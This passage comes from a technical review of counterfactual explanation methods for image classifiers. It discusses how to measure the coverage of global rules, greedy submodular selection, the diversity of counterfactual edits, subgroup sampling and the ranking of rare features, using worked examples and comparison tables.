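| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

In one photograph, a car blocks the road. Removing the car was enough to change the answers of people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DenseNet's answer changed only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo. Spanos and colleagues conclude that DenseNet does not understand scenes through the objects that people name.

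That may be right, but the test exaggerates the gap. Each sequence ends when the classifier's label flips, so a volunteer who wanted more edits than the classifier needed could not choose a later image. Errors also build up with each edit, and DenseNet may have reacted to these errors. The text gives 59.7 per cent as the share of DenseNet's images with errors, but the table gives it as the share without, so it is unclear how common they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to plan the edits, which may have favoured the Claude classifiers. Spanos and colleagues describe their group of volunteers as modest in size.

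They also pool the edits by counting which ones recur. For Claude 3 Haiku, the most common edits that changed "stop" to "move" involved cars, vegetation, poles and people, and they consider the vegetation link a mistake by the classifier. They found no consistent pattern for the convolutional networks, which they attribute to randomness in the networks' decisions. But a network that consistently relied on the brightness of the road would produce the same scattered counts, because brightness is not in the vocabulary of objects. The lack of a clear pattern may therefore mean that the vocabulary is missing the right feature.

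### What share of decisions a set of rules explains

The usual definitions of coverage come from research on tabular data, such as loan applications. AReS (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) summarises counterfactuals as if-then rules for groups of people, for example "if a rejected applicant under 30 has two loans, repay one". A rule covers everyone it applies to, and AReS separately counts the people who would still be rejected after the change. GLOBE-CE (Ley et al., 2023) looks for one direction of change for everybody and counts a person as covered only if moving in that direction changes the outcome.

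Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, describe global and group-wise explanations with closely related formulas. In simplified notation, they are

one fixed change for everyone: x′ = x + d

one direction, with a distance for each case: x′ = x + k · d

one direction for each group: x′ = x + k · d_g

Here d is the shared change, k is the distance for a particular case, and d_g is the direction for the case's group g. Earlier group-wise methods often formed the groups first and then searched for counterfactuals, or did the reverse. Furman and colleagues optimise the groups, directions and distances together, with a penalty that keeps the number of groups small. Without some limit on that number, every case could have its own group, and the method would cover every case but produce only local explanations.

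*Global Counterfactual Directions* applies the second formula to a generator's latent code, so its flip rates are coverage figures in GLOBE-CE's sense. Furman and colleagues tested global methods on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals. GLOBE-CE changed none of the labels, GLANCE changed 30 per cent and their own method changed all of them. Low coverage can therefore come from a poor search even when the classifier has general patterns to find. Furman and colleagues' method also made larger changes than GLANCE, with an average distance of 17.1 compared with 11.2. A large enough change can flip almost any label, so a coverage figure means little without a limit on the size of the edits.

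### Choosing a few rules that cover many images

A list of two hundred rules might explain nearly every decision, but nobody would read it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, faced a similar problem with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by weighting the features that contributed to it. To give a general view of a classifier, they select a small number of these explanations that together show as many important features as possible. The coverage of a selection V is

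c(V) = Σ_j I_j · 1[at least one explanation in V uses feature j]

where I_j is the importance of feature j, which is higher if the feature helps to explain many predictions. A feature counts once, however many of the selected explanations use it.

Finding the best selection is too slow for large collections, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a greedy method called submodular pick. It starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds whichever explanation contributes the most new coverage. "Submodular" means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a selection than it would to part of that selection. This property guarantees that the greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage for its size.

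The same procedure can choose rules that cover images. In an invented example, a classifier labels ten street photographs "cannot turn right". A rule explains a photograph if removing the feature named in the rule changes the label.

| Rule | Photographs it explains | Adds at first | Adds after "dense traffic" | Adds after "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | chosen | chosen |
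| Vehicle in the left lane | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | chosen |
| Wet road | 3, 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When limited to two rules, the greedy method picks dense traffic and red light, which together explain seven photographs. The left-lane and red-light rules would have explained eight. If a third rule is allowed, the method adds the left lane and also explains eight, but the other two rules now explain every photograph that dense traffic does. Checking for redundant rules at the end would remove dense traffic and leave the best pair.

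Photographs 9 and 10 remain unexplained. Photograph 9 shows both a vehicle in the left lane and a red light, and either is enough for the label, so removing only one doesn't change the label. AReS would count this photograph as covered because two rules apply to it, but GLOBE-CE's stricter definition would not, because it requires the label to change. Removing both features at once would show whether they explain the label. Photograph 10 has none of the four features, so explaining its label requires a new hypothesis.

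AttFind and the formulas for "Bedroom" use similar greedy methods. The evidence that this kind of selection helps people comes from text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people which of two classifiers would work better on new documents, and those who saw explanations chosen by submodular pick answered correctly more often than those who saw randomly chosen ones. Ribeiro and colleagues left the measure of importance for images to future work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. Change captions can avoid this problem, since "red light" can appear in the captions of many photographs.

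### Asking for a second counterfactual

When an image has several possible edits, a search that returns only the easiest one misses the others. DiVE, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for several edits of an image at once and penalises similarity between them. SCE, the method by Bender and colleagues that uses the lock, searches for the edits one after another.

Bender and colleagues made two counterfactuals per image with each method and compared which features had changed. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two sets of changes, measured in features such as hair colour or brightness, then

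diversity = 1 − cosine similarity(Δ₁, Δ₂)

The result is 0 if both edits change the same features in the same proportions, and 100 per cent if their changes are unrelated.

| Task | Best of ACE, DiME and FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 42.4% | 72.9% |
| Smile, with a copyright tag | 1.8% | 30.9% |
| Blond hair | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Brightness of a square | 1.6% | 95.5% |
| Tumour | 18.6% | 33.6% |

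For one blond portrait, SCE darkened the hair in one edit and changed features associated with the person's sex in the other. The second edit reveals the misleading feature, which a single counterfactual might have missed.

The lock makes the edits more varied. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with random variation on the squares, diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent. But the edits were almost as useful for repairing the classifier, removing 89.9 per cent of its errors compared with 93.4 per cent with the lock. That task has only one misleading feature, so we can't tell from it how much the lock would help with a classifier that has many. SCE also produced only one or two counterfactuals per image, because few images allowed more.

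Varied edits don't help with images that the method fails to flip. SCE flipped 53 per cent of the tumour images, while DiME flipped 93 per cent. However, all of SCE's flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier, compared with 45 per cent of DiME's. SCE therefore flipped 53 per cent of the images on both networks and DiME about 41 per cent, so SCE's lower success rate is less of a drawback than it seems.

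In its last step, SCE pools edits by grouping similar ones from the whole dataset, then ranks the groups by the average size of their changes. A group with large changes may contain only a few images, so the ranking does not measure coverage.

### Sampling rare groups on purpose

Random sampling is inefficient when a feature matters only in an uncommon kind of image. Suppose 2 per cent of street photographs show night scenes, and headlight glare decides the label in half of those. Glare is decisive in 1 per cent of all photographs, so edits to 100 random photographs have a 37 per cent chance of missing its effect. If the researchers make sure ten of the 100 photographs show night scenes, the chance falls to 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent.

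Subgroup sampling works only for groups that somebody thinks of in advance, such as night scenes or dark skin. It also changes how often each group appears in the pool, so results have to be reported separately for each group or weighted to restore its real share. There is little direct evidence on how much subgroup sampling improves pooled counterfactuals, but the tiny groups in Delzer and Bender's datasets suggest that it could matter.

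A rare feature that enters the pool may still rank low because of how features are counted. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied this problem in text classifiers. Adding up a word's scores over all documents favours common words, so "the" can rank highly through noise alone. Dividing that sum by the number of times the word occurs favours rare words, and a word that occurs once and happens to matter gets the highest possible score.

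Image features can also be ranked by total or by average. Suppose an edit to the eyebrows is decisive in 20 of the 200 faces where the researchers try it, and an edit to an eyepatch is decisive in the only face that has one. The eyebrows have the higher total, 20 to 1, but the eyepatch has the higher average, 100 per cent to 10. GIFT's request for recurring factors is closer to using the total. Mor and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a probability model that compares how often a word matters with how often it occurs without mattering. A simpler safeguard for images is to report both numbers and make more edits for any rare feature with a high average.

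### Which image studies report coverage

Several image studies report something that can serve as coverage, though the figures are not comparable.

| Method or study | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| StylEx | 25 to 100% | Images flipped by changing up to ten top attributes |
| *Global Counterfactual Directions* | 75 to 98% | Images flipped by one g-direction |
| Vasu and colleagues | About 85% | Held-back images of two scene classes that fit the formula |
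| Furman and colleagues, on Digits | 0 to 100% | Images flipped by each of three global methods |
| V-CECE, on street scenes | 81 to nearly 100% | Images flipped by a sequence of edits chosen for each image |
| GIFT | None for the whole list | Each rule has its own PNS |

V-CECE's figure is the least informative about global rules, because each image gets its own sequence.

GIFT's published scores still bound the coverage of its list. For the "old" classifier, GIFT tested six features one at a time, and the edits changed the label as predicted in 32, 14, 14, 10, 8 and 7 of the 200 faces. Together, the six rules explain 85 faces if these sets don't overlap, but only 32 if the largest set, for glasses, contains all the others. Coverage is therefore between 16 and 42.5 per cent, and for at least 115 faces, none of the six edits changed the label as predicted. Some of those faces need a combination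 of edits, and in others the editor probably failed. A list of the unexplained faces would let readers check which explanation applies to each.

The images that the rules don't explain are also the best place to look for missing features. Suppose the rules explain 90 per cent of decisions, and another feature is decisive in 1 per cent of all images, none of which the rules explain. That feature is then decisive in 10 per cent of the unexplained images. A second pool drawn only from those images needs 29 edits for a 95 per cent chance of including the feature, whereas a pool drawn from all images needs 299. If the generator can't draw the feature, the second pool will miss it too. Saliency maps of the unexplained images may then be more useful, as they were for the blue borders around the aeroplanes.
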